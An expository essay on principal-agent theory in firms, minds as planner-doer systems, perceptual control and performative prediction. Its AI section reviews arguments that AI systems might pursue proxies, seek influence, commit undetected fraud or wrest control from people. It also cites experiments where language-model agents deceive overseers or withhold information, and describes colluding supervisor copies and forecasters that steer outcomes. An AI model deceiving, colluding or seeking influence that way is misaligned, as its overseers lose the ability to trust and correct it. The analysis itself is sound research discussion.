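Williamson expected some control to be lost even if subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. This loss does not come from the subordinates' own goals, so it is not divergence. Differing goals make *a* smaller still. The distinction matters because a bonus may help when a subordinate does not want to carry out an instruction, but not when the subordinate received the wrong one.

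Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit on firm size disappears if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this depends on bold extra assumptions and that later mathematical work refuted it. Their own claim goes further than Williamson's. They simulated organisations in which the quality of communication changes over time, and concluded that every organisation eventually reaches a point where those in charge no longer have the information to find out what is wrong. They call this a conjecture that the simulation makes plausible. It would be hard to test, since a firm still under control may not have reached that point yet.

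Survey evidence suggests that the loss depends on what a manager is trying to control. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control by results with control by watching how people work. Control by results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control of behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The paper's explanation is that how closely managers watch people depends on local conditions, so it should vary. This is hard to reconcile with a single fixed value of *a*. The teachers' problem also applies here, because the results that pass most easily down a hierarchy are the ones somebody can measure.

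Dessein and Holden (2021) model middle managers who enjoy power and therefore keep decisions that they ought to hand down. This makes a firm of a given size and shape too centralised. A firm that anticipates the problem has fewer layers and stays smaller, partly because some middle managers would reduce its value. The owner cannot solve the problem just by ordering managers to delegate, because the owner has left the choice of whether to delegate to them.

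### When the supervisor joins the other side

A controller can hire a supervisor to observe a subordinate, but the supervisor and subordinate may do better by cooperating against the controller. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, built a theory of organisations around such coalitions. He concluded that they can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

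A simplified version of his model has a builder, an inspector and a customer. The builder knows whether a job is easy. If it is easy and the customer does not find out, the builder keeps an extra £10,000. The inspector sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can show or hide it but cannot forge it. An inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing by showing the proof, while the builder would pay up to £10,000 to have it hidden.

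The customer can prevent this by paying the inspector a reward for proof that is at least as large as the bribe. If the builder can secretly pass on the full £10,000, the reward must also be £10,000, and the proof saves the customer nothing. If secrecy is awkward and only £8,000 of the £10,000 reaches the inspector, a reward of £8,000 is enough and the customer saves £2,000. Suppose half of all jobs are easy and the inspector finds proof in half of those. The customer then saves an average of £500 per job, so the inspector is worth hiring only if the salary is less than £500 per job. With an honest inspector, the average saving would be £2,500 per job.

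This assumes that the customer cannot recover the rewards by paying a lower salary. An inspector who did not mind risk might accept almost no salary for a chance at the reward, and the customer could then recover most of what collusion costs. The customer can also give the builder less to hide, for example with a contract that makes easy jobs less profitable. The builder and the inspector would then have less to gain from a bribe, but the builder might also have less reason to work efficiently.

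The builder may prefer to pay the inspector not to visit. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the controller can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Otherwise the controller has to worry about inspectors who skip the visit as well as those who lie about what they found.

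### Employees and the parts of one agent

The parts of a single mind or program lack several protections that employees have. Workers who dislike a contract can leave, so the fixed sum has to be high enough to keep them. A part usually has nowhere else to go, and it may not need pay. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, a reward is a number that a manager feeds into its subordinate's learning, and the manager gives up nothing by making that number larger. Dai's controller can replace its subordinate's interests altogether, and whoever runs a program can copy or delete it.

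These powers remove some agency costs. If a part does not mind risk and its reward is free, the controller has no reason to stop at half the output. But the teacher's case does not depend on risk or wages. A controller that can give a part any goal still has to express the goal through something the part can be trained or checked on, and the part may neglect everything else. Padding is also possible whenever a part can affect the measure with less effort than it takes to do the work.

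A controller that can copy its parts can give several copies the same job and compare the results. If a part demands too much, the controller can replace it with a copy. However, if one copy supervises another and they share a goal, the supervisor may hide evidence without being bribed. To keep the supervisor honest, the controller must then offer a reward that the supervisor values more than the goal, and it cannot tell how large that reward should be if it does not know the goal.

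The lack of enforceable contracts hurts both the controller and its parts. Unlike an employee whose employer withholds a bonus, a part cannot go to court, so it has little reason to work for a reward next year from a controller that could rewrite the part tomorrow. The controller cannot make a binding promise, just as a head of company may be unable to commit to a budget cap. If the part does something irreversible, there may be no outside party that can compensate the controller.

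### What the theory implies for AI

Economists and AI researchers have argued about how far these models apply to AI systems that do work for people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue proxies for what people want and some of them seek influence, until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this did not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. He took Christiano to be predicting enormous *agency rents*, the amount a subordinate gets above the minimum it would work for.

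Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined that literature, consulted several economists, and concluded that it neither supports Christiano's story nor counts against it. When they asked Christiano, he said he expected agency rents of an ordinary size. The danger in his story comes later, when AI systems use what they have gained to increase their influence. Similarly, if a worker used her wages to buy a gun and shot her employer, an economist measuring agency rents would count only the wages, not the harm from the shooting.

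Dai questioned whether there would be any rents. If workers compete for a job, or the controller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, imperfect monitoring alone does not give the worker a surplus. The standard contract supports his point, since the controller loses half the ideal surplus and the worker still gets nothing extra. Carlier and Davidson accepted the correction and now say that AI systems *could* get some rents, rather than that they *will*. Rents are more likely when the controller does not know how hard the worker finds the job. It must then offer enough to attract a worker who finds the job hard, and one who finds it easy keeps the difference. Carlier and Davidson add that AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition and reduce rents, while harder tasks and weaker monitoring should increase them.

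Carlier and Davidson found the models less useful for cases where an AI system does something its designers never imagined. Their example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all the economic models leave out this kind of accident because they assume that the controller knows every action the subordinate could take. The economists whom Carlier and Davidson spoke to were not impressed by the few models that include such ignorance, because the conclusions followed almost directly from the assumptions.

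Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand models, which are still useful. He also thought that employers are often unaware of what their staff might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it were a large part of real agency problems. He is right that a simple model can be useful, but whether a particular controller has overlooked something catastrophic is a factual question that neither kind of model can settle.

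Carlier and Davidson raise two further difficulties. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the controller is worse at reasoning than the subordinate. One reader noted that they had not explained how they searched, which matters for a claim that few such papers exist. Small changes in the models' assumptions can also change the best contract completely. Carlier and Davidson therefore see no general answer to how large AI agency rents will be, though they think new models of particular cases could help.

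A separate dispute concerned enforcement. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's case depends on institutions that can catch and punish an AI system that abuses its position. People sometimes get away with fraud, and a more capable system might do so more often. A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post thought this took contracts too literally, because people will mostly delegate to AI systems by setting the systems' motivations, which courts don't have to enforce. This is a fair reply if people can install the motivations they intend, but then the difficulty is in writing the contract rather than enforcing it.

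*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI goals with contracts that do not cover every situation, such as a contract for peas that leaves out what happens if they arrive rotten. Such gaps are normal in human contracts and perhaps unavoidable. The paper proposes using what lawyers and economists know about them to understand how an AI system can depart from what people meant.

*Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) applies principal-agent theory to groups of AI agents built on language models. One agent cannot fully observe another, because each can take in only a limited amount of text and may have information or internal workings that the other cannot inspect. Some experiments also suggest that such agents disclose information selectively or deceive their overseers when their goals conflict. The comparison with firms is reasonable, because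 economists expect agency costs in firms when monitoring is difficult and goals conflict. The size of these costs still has to be measured in each system, since an AI agent may respond to a reward quite differently from a human worker.

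## The mind modelled as an organisation

Economists have also applied the theory of the firm to one person's struggle with temptation. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Thaler and Shefrin (1981) describe a mind with a *planner*, which cares about the person's whole life, and a series of *doers*, which take the actions and care only about the present. Shefrin (2025) calls this the first formal economic model with two systems in one decision-maker.

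In a 1978 version of the article, Shefrin and Thaler give each period its own doer. The doer in period *t* decides how much to consume, *c*ₜ, and gets pleasure *Z*ₜ(*c*ₜ), which always increases with consumption. The planner consumes nothing and, like Dai's controller, cannot act. Its utility, V(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …), depends on the pleasures of all the doers. If nothing stops the first doer, it will borrow against the person's entire future income and spend the money at once.

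The planner can restrict the doer's options, for example by forbidding it to borrow. It can also change what the doer enjoys. Shefrin and Thaler assume that the planner can weaken a doer's appetite only by spoiling some of its pleasure, as guilt does.

Suppose a person earns £100 on each of two days and gets √*c* of pleasure from spending £*c*. With no control, the first day's doer borrows the second day's £100 and spends £200, for a total pleasure of 14.1. A ban on borrowing limits each doer to £100 and raises the total to 20. If the planner relies on guilt instead, the first doer maximises √*c* − θ*c*, where θ is the strength of the guilt. With θ = 0.05 it spends £100, but its pleasure is only 10 − 5 = 5. The second doer needs no guilt because no later day follows, so it gets 10 and the total is 15. (The planner could raise this to 15.8 with enough guilt to make the first doer stop at £40.)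 Guilt is better than no control, but the ban is much better because it doesn't reduce the pleasure of spending.

Rules have drawbacks too. Somebody has to enforce them, and they may forbid spending that the planner would have approved, such as an urgent medical bill. They also have loopholes. For example, an annuity that pays a fixed sum each month does not restrain anyone who can borrow against it.

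Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to a bank owner who hires a loan officer. The owner used to assess applicants using a computerised credit score and an interview. The officer is just as good at judging applicants but does not keep the profits, so the owner may do better to drop the interviews and rely on the score. As a compromise, the owner can let the officer decide only middling cases, excluding loans to friends. People adopt similar compromises when they refuse to borrow except for a house or a car.

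Such rules could explain some odd financial behaviour. Christmas clubs, which hold people's savings until December, were popular for years although they paid no interest. Some savers borrowed against their own savings accounts, at a higher rate than the accounts paid, when they could have withdrawn the money. Many students turned down subsidised loans that they could have put in the bank for a guaranteed profit.

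People also change their own incentives. Some alcoholics take a drug that makes them sick as soon as they drink, and some college basketball players asked for contracts that paid $10,000 immediately on graduation. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described a way to change incentives purely in the mind. One doughnut has almost no effect on a dieter's weight, so the dieter treats each doughnut as a decision about all future doughnuts. This works only if the dieter believes that a single lapse would ruin the diet.

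The economist Robert Strotz had already explained in 1955, without using a planner, why people restrict their own choices. In his model, tastes change as a reward gets closer, so today's self tries to restrict what tomorrow's self can choose. Shefrin and Thaler reply that changing tastes are not enough to explain this. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one, and the planner represents that judgement. But the savings clubs do not show that planner and doer are active at the same time, since someone who is calm in the bank and tempted only in the shop would join one too.

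### Self-control at a price

*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) describes a patient *long-run self* that controls a series of *short-run selves*, each of which lives for one period. Both kinds enjoy the present equally, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self chooses how much self-control to exert, and then the short-run self acts. Exerting self-control changes what the short-run self prefers, but lowers the utility of both selves.

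In the simplest version, the cost is *g* times the pleasure forgone, meaning the difference between the most enjoyable option available now and the one the person takes. Suppose that cake is worth 10 now and nothing later, while fruit is worth 4 now and 9 later. Choosing fruit means forgoing 6 units of immediate pleasure, so the long-run self compares

cake: 10

fruit: 4 + 9 − 6*g* = 13 − 6*g*

It chooses fruit only if *g* is below 0.5. If the person orders lunch the day before, neither option gives pleasure at the time of the decision, so choosing fruit takes no self-control and the person orders it whatever the value of *g*. The person may therefore order fruit on Monday and choose cake on Tuesday without any change in tastes.

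This also explains why people avoid temptations they would have resisted. With *g* = 0.3, the person chooses fruit even when the cake is on the table, but the fruit is then worth only 11.2, compared with 13 when the cake is removed.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that their two selves together make the same choices as a single decision-maker whose utility falls when she uses self-control. In their savings example, a person keeps a fixed fraction δ/(1 + *g*(1 − δ)) of her wealth each period, where δ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one and *g* measures how much using self-control lowers her utility. With δ = 0.9, she keeps 90 per cent if *g* = 0 and about 82 per cent if *g* = 1. They acknowledge that the model can equally well be described as a single self with two interacting subsystems, so one cannot infer two agents from a good fit to someone's choices.

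They also use the model to explain a puzzle about gambling. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. The economist Matthew Rabin showed that, under standard theory, someone who refuses this bet at every level of wealth below $350,000 would also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670 when she has $340,000. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet.

In Fudenberg and Levine's explanation, people decide how much to save while at a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and then take a limited amount of cash to a nightclub. They spend all of a small cash windfall at the nightclub, but would save most of the same amount if it arrived in their bank account. Someone with $300 in her pocket therefore judges the small bet by its effect on her evening, and turns it down because losing $100 matters more than gaining $105. She judges the large bet against her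 total wealth and accepts it. A rival model gives the same answer without a long-run self. It has a separate self for each period, and each self overvalues its own present.

An experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin bears more directly on how hard it is to exercise self-control. They asked people to memorise a number, then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad on the way to another room. When the desserts were on the table, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering two. When people saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, not a significant difference. In the cake example, a longer number might raise *g* from 0.4 to 0.6, enough to change the choice from fruit to cake.

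Fudenberg and Levine prefer a cost that rises faster than the pleasure forgone. Suppose the cost is 0.1 times the square of that pleasure, and the only options are fruit and yogurt, which is worth 7 now and 5 later. Fruit is then worth 13 − 0.9 = 12.1 and yogurt 12, so the person takes fruit. Adding cake to the options lowers fruit to 9.4 and yogurt to 11.1, so she takes yogurt. The cake changes her choice even though she does not eat it. A proportional cost could not produce this reversal, because adding cake would lower the values of fruit and yogurt by the same amount.

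They support the rising cost with psychological research suggesting that self-control is a limited resource that people use up. That research is now in doubt. In 2016, more than 20 laboratories repeated one of its standard experiments and found almost no effect.

In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) also point out a problem with timing in their original model. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, and a period lasts an hour, cake that will arrive in 61 minutes does not tempt it. Adding an empty period before a reward can therefore change the prediction completely. The problem disappears if the short-run self looks a little further ahead. In Fudenberg and Levine's *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, a horizon of one day fits most of the data.

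### A planner that knows less than the doer

In both of these models, the controller knows how much the subordinate will enjoy each option. Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, drop this assumption. They model three conflicts between brain systems:

- *Asymmetric information*: one system knows something that the other does not.
- *Temporal horizon*: one system looks ahead, while the other cares only about the present.
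- *Incentive salience*: one system's motivation to consume is biased, so that it wants more than the other thinks worthwhile.

In slides from 2005, Brocas and Carrillo set out a version with the first two conflicts. In each of two periods, the doer's payoff is θ*u*(*c*) − *n*, where *c* is consumption, *n* is work, and θ is how much the doer values consumption at that moment. Only the doer knows θ. The planner wants to maximise the sum of these payoffs over both periods, and can forbid any combination of consumption and work. The person can save or borrow at interest.

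If the planner knew θ, it would order as much work as possible in the first period, because savings earn interest. It would also allow more consumption when θ was high. The doer's consumption in that period would not affect how hard it had to work then.

An example shows why this fails when only the doer knows θ. Suppose an evening out costs five hours' wages, each hour of work reduces pleasure by one unit, and savings earn 10 per cent by the next day. Paying for the evening then means 5.5 more hours of work tomorrow. A great evening is worth 8 units and an ordinary one 3, so the planner wants the doer to go out only if the evening will be great. But if the doer has to work a full day either way, it will always claim the evening will be great, because somebody else does the extra work tomorrow.

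The planner can solve this by letting the doer off four hours' work if it stays in. The doer then stays in on an ordinary evening, because four free hours are worth more to it, but still goes out for a great one. The rule works because it moves part of the sacrifice for going out into the only period the doer cares about. The planner loses something, because the four hours missed today become 4.4 tomorrow, but much less than the 2.5 units it would lose on every ordinary evening out. The planner can also tell from the doer's choice which kind of evening it was. In the second period there is no future to consider, so the two agree and the planner imposes no restrictions.

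Brocas and Carrillo also derive *decreasing impatience* from these two conflicts. This is the tendency to mind a delay more when it starts now than when it starts next year. Most models include it as an assumption.

When the conflict comes from incentive salience instead, the planner does best by capping consumption. In a 2006 version, Brocas and Carrillo summarise this rule as "consume what you want, just don't abuse". The doer is like the office manager with a capped budget, who knows best what is needed but always wants too much.

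Many people follow rules like these, such as not going out until they have finished their work. But parents and teachers also teach this rule, and a single planner that did not trust its own judgement in the evening might adopt it too. In their 2005 slides, Brocas and Carrillo say that neuroscience supports conflict and restricted access within the brain. They list the hierarchy, and the assumption that the myopic system holds the private information, as modelling choices with "no evidence yet".

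### Rationing resources between tasks

Parts of a brain may also compete without temptation. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014) consider a person doing three tasks at once. A different brain system performs each task and wants enough resources to do it perfectly. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources among them to get the best overall performance. It knows what one system needs, but the other two have private information about their needs.

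A simplified version has two systems that share 10 units. One needs 3 and the other 9, so they are 2 units short. If large shortfalls do disproportionate harm, a coordinator that knew these needs would split the shortage equally and give them 2 and 8. But if it relied on what the systems reported, the first could report a need of 5 and get the 3 it needs.

The coordinator can instead guarantee each system 5 units and let one exceed this only if the other leaves some unused. The first then takes 3 and the second gets 7. This rule is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each part does best by reporting truthfully and following the rule. The first system gets all it needs, and the second cannot get more than 7 by asking for more. The drawback is that the whole shortage falls on the harder task.

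In the full model, the best rule likewise gives each system with private needs a cap that falls as the other's demand rises. The systems do not have to report anything in words, because each can use resources as they arrive until it has enough, and the coordinator decides whether to supply more to those that have used up their share.

Alonso and colleagues predict that people will perform easy tasks perfectly and hard ones less well, even when the tasks compete. They also predict inertia, because a coordinator that learns from experience will give more resources to a system that needed more in the past. They say both predictions match existing experiments. This match gives the model some support, but they knew about those experiments when they built it.

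Alonso and colleagues base their case for a coordinator on brain imaging. Several studies found that parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front and side of the brain, are more active when people do two tasks at once than when they do either alone or one after the other. One study found no such increase. Alonso and colleagues add that some other brain process could do the coordinator's job without affecting their theory. The systems are also "selfish" only in a weak sense: their neurons respond only to the features they detect and keep firing while they have input and resources. A system can do this without having a model of the coordinator or planning to deceive it.

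Alonso and colleagues take the division into systems as given. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, offer a reason why it might have evolved. They compare a fully connected design with one in which two separate modules recommend actions and a third picks between them. The effects of harmful mutations spread through the connected design, while the modular one can often ignore a damaged module. If each module has two mutations, all six affect the connected design, but at most two affect the modular one. The modular population therefore grows faster in a stable environment. Much of this advantage comes from the assumption about how damage spreads, so the result does not show that human brains have separate modules.

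### The search for separate valuation systems

Fudenberg and Levine, like Brocas and Carrillo, cite a 2004 brain-imaging study in support of their models. In it, Samuel McClure, David Laibson and colleagues scanned people who were choosing between a smaller gift certificate sooner and a larger one later. The certificates were worth $5 to $40. The earlier one was available that day in some choices and not until weeks later in others.

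One group of areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active when people could get a certificate that day. A second group, made up of lateral prefrontal and parietal areas, was active whatever the delays. In choices that included an immediate reward, people tended to pick the later reward when the second group was relatively more active. McClure and colleagues concluded that one system values immediate rewards and another values rewards more evenly over time.

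However, people also value a reward more when they can have it at once, so activity in the first group of areas might have reflected how much people valued the options rather than whether a reward was immediate. In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested this by keeping the immediate option fixed at $20 and changing only the size and delay of the alternative. They used each person's choices to work out how quickly delay reduced the value of money to them. For example, someone indifferent between $20 now and $40 in three months values the delayed $40 the same as $20 now.

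Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value each person placed on the delayed reward, as inferred from their choices. If these areas had belonged to an impulsive system, their activity should have dropped much faster with delay than this value did, but it did not in either patient or impatient people. This is strong evidence against the claim that these areas track the value of only immediate rewards, although these scans average over many neurons and could miss smaller groups that respond differently to delay.

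Later studies suggest that the brain has a shared measure of value that other processes can influence. In 2009, Todd Hare and colleagues scanned dieters while they chose foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both taste and health in the dieters who controlled themselves, but only taste in the others. A lateral prefrontal area was more active when dieters used self-control, and it appeared to influence the ventromedial activity. In 2010, Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex. People then chose immediate rewards more often, but their ratings of how attractive the rewards were did not change. This suggests that the area helps people act on their valuations rather than holding a second set of valuations.

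Brocas and Carrillo have changed their model accordingly. In *Value computation and modulation* (2021), one system computes the value of a food from a simple attribute such as taste, and another can adjust that value at a cost, for example to account for health. This is closer to Fudenberg and Levine's model, which assumes that self-control is costly but does not require a separate set of values for the present. The evidence supports the 2008 model less well, in which the doer has its own goal and hides information from the planner.

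The dispute about how many systems there are extends beyond choices about money and food. *Dual Process Theories in Behavioral Economics and Neuroeconomics* reports that philosophers and cognitive scientists have questioned both the foundations of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Bechtel (2023) argues in *Rethinking cognitive architecture* that the brain contains many kinds of information processor, connected in a *heterarchical* network, which has no single chain of command. On this view, a model in which a planner directs a doer may describe some episodes of self-control well without describing how the brain as a whole works.

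### Parts that take turns

Sceptics of the coffee story hold that a person has many drives but only one planning process, which the drives take turns directing. The economic models are more compatible with this view than they look. Thaler and Shefrin's doers make no plans, and only one exists at a time. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run selves take the best option in front of them. Brocas and Carrillo's doer must work out what it can gain by misleading the planner, but this takes only one step of reasoning.

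Experiments in which people do two tasks at once give the sceptics some support. People usually respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when they do each task alone, and their brain activity is lower than the sum of the activity for the separate tasks. These results show that some resource in the brain is limited, but they do not prove that there is only one planner, because two planners competing for the same resources would also slow each other down.

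The case for parallel strategists relies mostly on experience. Late at night, a person who dreads tomorrow may want to go to bed but also want to stay up to put it off, and may feel as if part of them is scheming to keep them awake. A simpler explanation is that browsing the internet has relieved dread before, so the thought of browsing has become attractive. That association can interfere with the person's plans without being a plan itself. To show that a second strategist exists, one would need to find a new plan with several steps that someone formed while consciously planning something else. None of the experiments above tested for this.

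People therefore probably weigh many things in parallel but do most of their elaborate planning for one goal at a time. Parts that take turns can still undermine each other's goals. Someone who wants to drink in the evening can use their whole intelligence to hide a bottle, then wake up wanting to stop. No part of them has to scheme during the day, because the bottle will still be there that evening.

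## Controllers that work by prediction

A planner that restricts the doer or spoils its pleasures has to know what tempts the doer. A thermostat needs less supervision. Someone sets a target temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the actual temperature and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. William Powers, who applied the engineering of such devices to psychology, thought that nervous systems consist of layers of similar controllers, each setting the targets for the layer below.

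His *perceptual control theory* starts from a single loop. As Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011) explain in *Perceptual Control Theory*, a controller senses some quantity *p*, compares it with a *reference value* *r*, and acts in proportion to the difference. Once the loop settles,

*p* = *r* × *G*/(1 + *G*) + *D*/(1 + *G*)

Here *G* is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly the controller's output affects what it senses, and *D* is the change an outside disturbance would cause if nothing opposed it. Suppose the target is 20 and a disturbance would lower the reading by 10. The reading settles at 17 with a gain of 9 and at 19.7 with a gain of 99.

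The controller varies its actions to keep its perception steady. In one demonstration, people use a mouse to trace a rectangle on a screen with a dot, while the computer distorts how the mouse moves the dot. The dot follows the rectangle, but people don't notice that their hand is moving in an almost perfect circle.

Reflexes made the need for layers clear. The knee-jerk reflex automatically resists disturbances to the muscle, so it should also resist when the brain tries to move the leg. Powers proposed that the brain changes the reflex's reference value, and the reflex then moves the leg. Higher levels work the same way. In an example from *The Take Control Course*, the goal of being successful sets the goal of meeting deadlines, which sets the goal of staying late. Powers and colleagues propose eleven levels, which they still call tentative.

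Like the coffee process, a subordinate of this kind finds another way when something blocks it. But its delegated goal is a number that the controller can change at any moment. When the controller settled on tea, it would set the coffee target to zero and the search would end. Problems arise when two controllers set the same target.

### Two controllers and one variable

Suppose two people share a room. One has a cooler and wants 10 degrees, and the other has a heater and wants 20. Each pushes the temperature *x* towards their target with a force equal to the remaining gap times a strength *k*. The temperature stops changing when the two pushes cancel:

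*k*(10 − *x*) + *k*(20 − *x*) = 0, which gives *x* = 15

With *k* = 1, each pushes with a force of 5. If both raise *k* to 10, each pushes with a force of 50 and the room stays at 15.

Either owner could gain by raising *k* alone. If only the heater's owner raises it to 3, the room settles at 17.5. The cooler's owner then has a reason to do the same, which brings the room back to 15, with the heater and cooler each pushing three times as hard as at first. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes Powers's conclusion that conflict does more damage when the controllers are better. He thought conflict disabled parts of the brain as effectively as cutting them out.

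An observer might never notice the conflict. If somebody opens a window that pushes the temperature down with a force of 4, the room cools by 2 degrees when both strengths are 1, but by only 0.2 when both are 10. In the second case, the room seems to have a good thermostat set to 15. *Social Control* (2021) warns researchers that a variable in a conflict can appear to be under control when it is not. An observer who took Dennett's intentional stance would attribute to the whole a goal that neither part has, and would predict the temperature accurately, even though neither person can get the temperature they want.

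Inside a hierarchy, such a conflict arises when two higher controllers send different reference values to the same subordinate. The subordinate matches the combined value, so it has no error of its own, but both higher controllers fall short of their goals. This is not divergence, because the subordinate has no contrary goal. Powers and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to be a good person and therefore wants to be both firm and accommodating. Trying harder at both does not help, but the person can change what being good requires.

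*Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* (Mansell and Huddy, 2020) describes a simulation of this remedy. Each of the twenty simulated agents had a top-level system that set two conflicting goals. When errors persisted, the agents made random changes to their own connections, a process Powers called *reorganization*. They regained more control by changing the top level than by changing the two conflicting goals. The simulation shows that the remedy works in agents built according to the theory, but not whether people are built that way.

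Evidence from living creatures supports feedback better than it supports the eleven levels. Rats that had to press a lever for all their food kept eating 20 to 25 grams a day, whether a gram required 20 presses or 1,000. We would expect this if the rats were controlling their intake, and a simple theory in which rewards strengthen behaviour does not explain it. Mansell and Huddy also report a study in which 24 people followed a moving target with a cursor. A model with two levels fitted their movements better than a model with one level when the target moved predictably, but the two models fitted about equally well when it did not. Very few studies compare these models with a rival theory.

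### A goal as a prediction

*Allostatic Self-efficacy* groups perceptual control theory with *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed. Both theories extend *predictive coding*, an idea about perception, to action. In predictive coding, each level of the brain predicts what the level below will detect, and the level below sends back only the error. When the brain correctly predicts what a laptop screen will look like, the lower levels send back very little.

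When a prediction and an observation disagree, the brain weights each by its *precision*, meaning how reliable it seems. If a level predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the senses indicate 35, equal weights give a new estimate of 36. If the prediction has three times the weight of the observation, the estimate is 36.5.

In active inference, an agent can also remove the error by changing the world. Kulveit explains this in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea can give up the prediction or pick up the cup. Higher levels predict roughly where the hand will be, and lower levels fill in what each muscle must do. Without further assumptions, such an agent would only try to make its surroundings predictable. The theory therefore includes *fixed priors*, predictions that evidence cannot revise.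 A chilled person cannot learn to treat a body temperature of 35 degrees as normal, so they have to warm up. Over time they also learn to predict that they will wear a sweater in cold weather, and this prediction works as a goal.

A subordinate's goal is then a forecast from its controller that the subordinate tries to make true. How firmly the controller holds the forecast matters as much as its content. If the controller expects coffee but holds that forecast loosely, the subordinate can remove the error by reporting failure, and the controller will stop expecting coffee. If the controller holds the forecast too firmly, it forecasts poorly, because a forecast that also serves as an order is accurate only when the order succeeds. A man who is certain he will be wearing his sweater outside will be wrong if the sweater is in the wash.

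Filan doubted that action and perception are as alike as this suggests. We normally revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but when a desire isn't met we try to change the world. A person who wants tea and predicts seeing a cup of it could remove the prediction error by looking at a photograph, and would still have no tea. A defender could add predictions about the cup's warmth and weight, but any list of sensations is still a proxy for having the tea. Similarly, a candle under a thermostat's sensor can switch off the heating while the rest of the room is cold.

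Kulveit thinks the predictive account of perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, while its extension to action is more disputed. He compares the theory's unfinished mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He suspects that attempts to apply the theory to all living things may be too ambitious.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wants one theory of agency to cover parts of minds, people and companies, raises a different objection, that active inference lets an agent compete with other agents but treats everything inside the agent as cooperative. He argues that the main obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same agent, and that a goal that can learn from experience should learn to win such conflicts.

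The shared room illustrates Ngo's objection. Suppose two parts of an agent predict 10 and 20, and the agent weights them equally, which gives 15. If the second part claims three times as much confidence as it has, the average rises to 17.5, just as it did when the heater's owner tripled the heater's strength. Averaging by confidence is not incentive-compatible, because a part can pull the result towards its own prediction by exaggerating. Ngo would replace it with arrangements such as prediction markets, in which parts bet on their forecasts. He admits that his understanding of active inference is incomplete, and a layer of neurons that only passes on errors cannot exaggerate its confidence. His objection is stronger for companies, whose parts can.

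### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even if a controller's only goal is prediction, its subordinate's forecasts can change the behavior of people who hear them. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true when somebody makes it, and a self-refuting prophecy as one that becomes less likely to.

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a bank will fail. Some depositors read it and withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The only forecast that is correct after depositors have read it is 0.5, the solution to *p* = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

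Now suppose the controller penalises the forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected penalty is

(0.1 + 0.8*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.9 − 0.8*p*)*p*² = 0.1 + 0.6*p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and is only 0.1 at *p* = 0 or 1. The only fully honest forecast, 0.5, is therefore the worst one the forecaster can make, because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as a coin toss. A forecaster who announces certain failure or certain survival misstates the probability by 0.1 but makes the outcome much easier to predict.

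Rewarding accuracy therefore rewards the forecaster for steering the outcome, whether or not the bank survives. If the probability of failure were 0.12 + 0.8*p* instead, announcing survival would bring a penalty of 0.12 and announcing failure only 0.08. The forecaster would then do best by ruining the bank, even though it didn't want the bank to fail and gained nothing else from the failure.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for predictions that affect their own targets. They distinguished a *stable* prediction, which is still the best fit to the data after people have responded to it, from an *optimal* one, which has the smallest error when each prediction is scored on the data that results from it. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1.

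How a forecaster learns determines which of these it reaches. Suppose it starts at 0.9, observes how often such banks fail, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. It moves to 0.82, then 0.756, and approaches 0.5. Each time, it treats the latest data as a fact about banks and ignores how its own forecast affected them. A forecaster that tries different announcements and keeps those with the lowest penalty will instead move towards 0 or 1.

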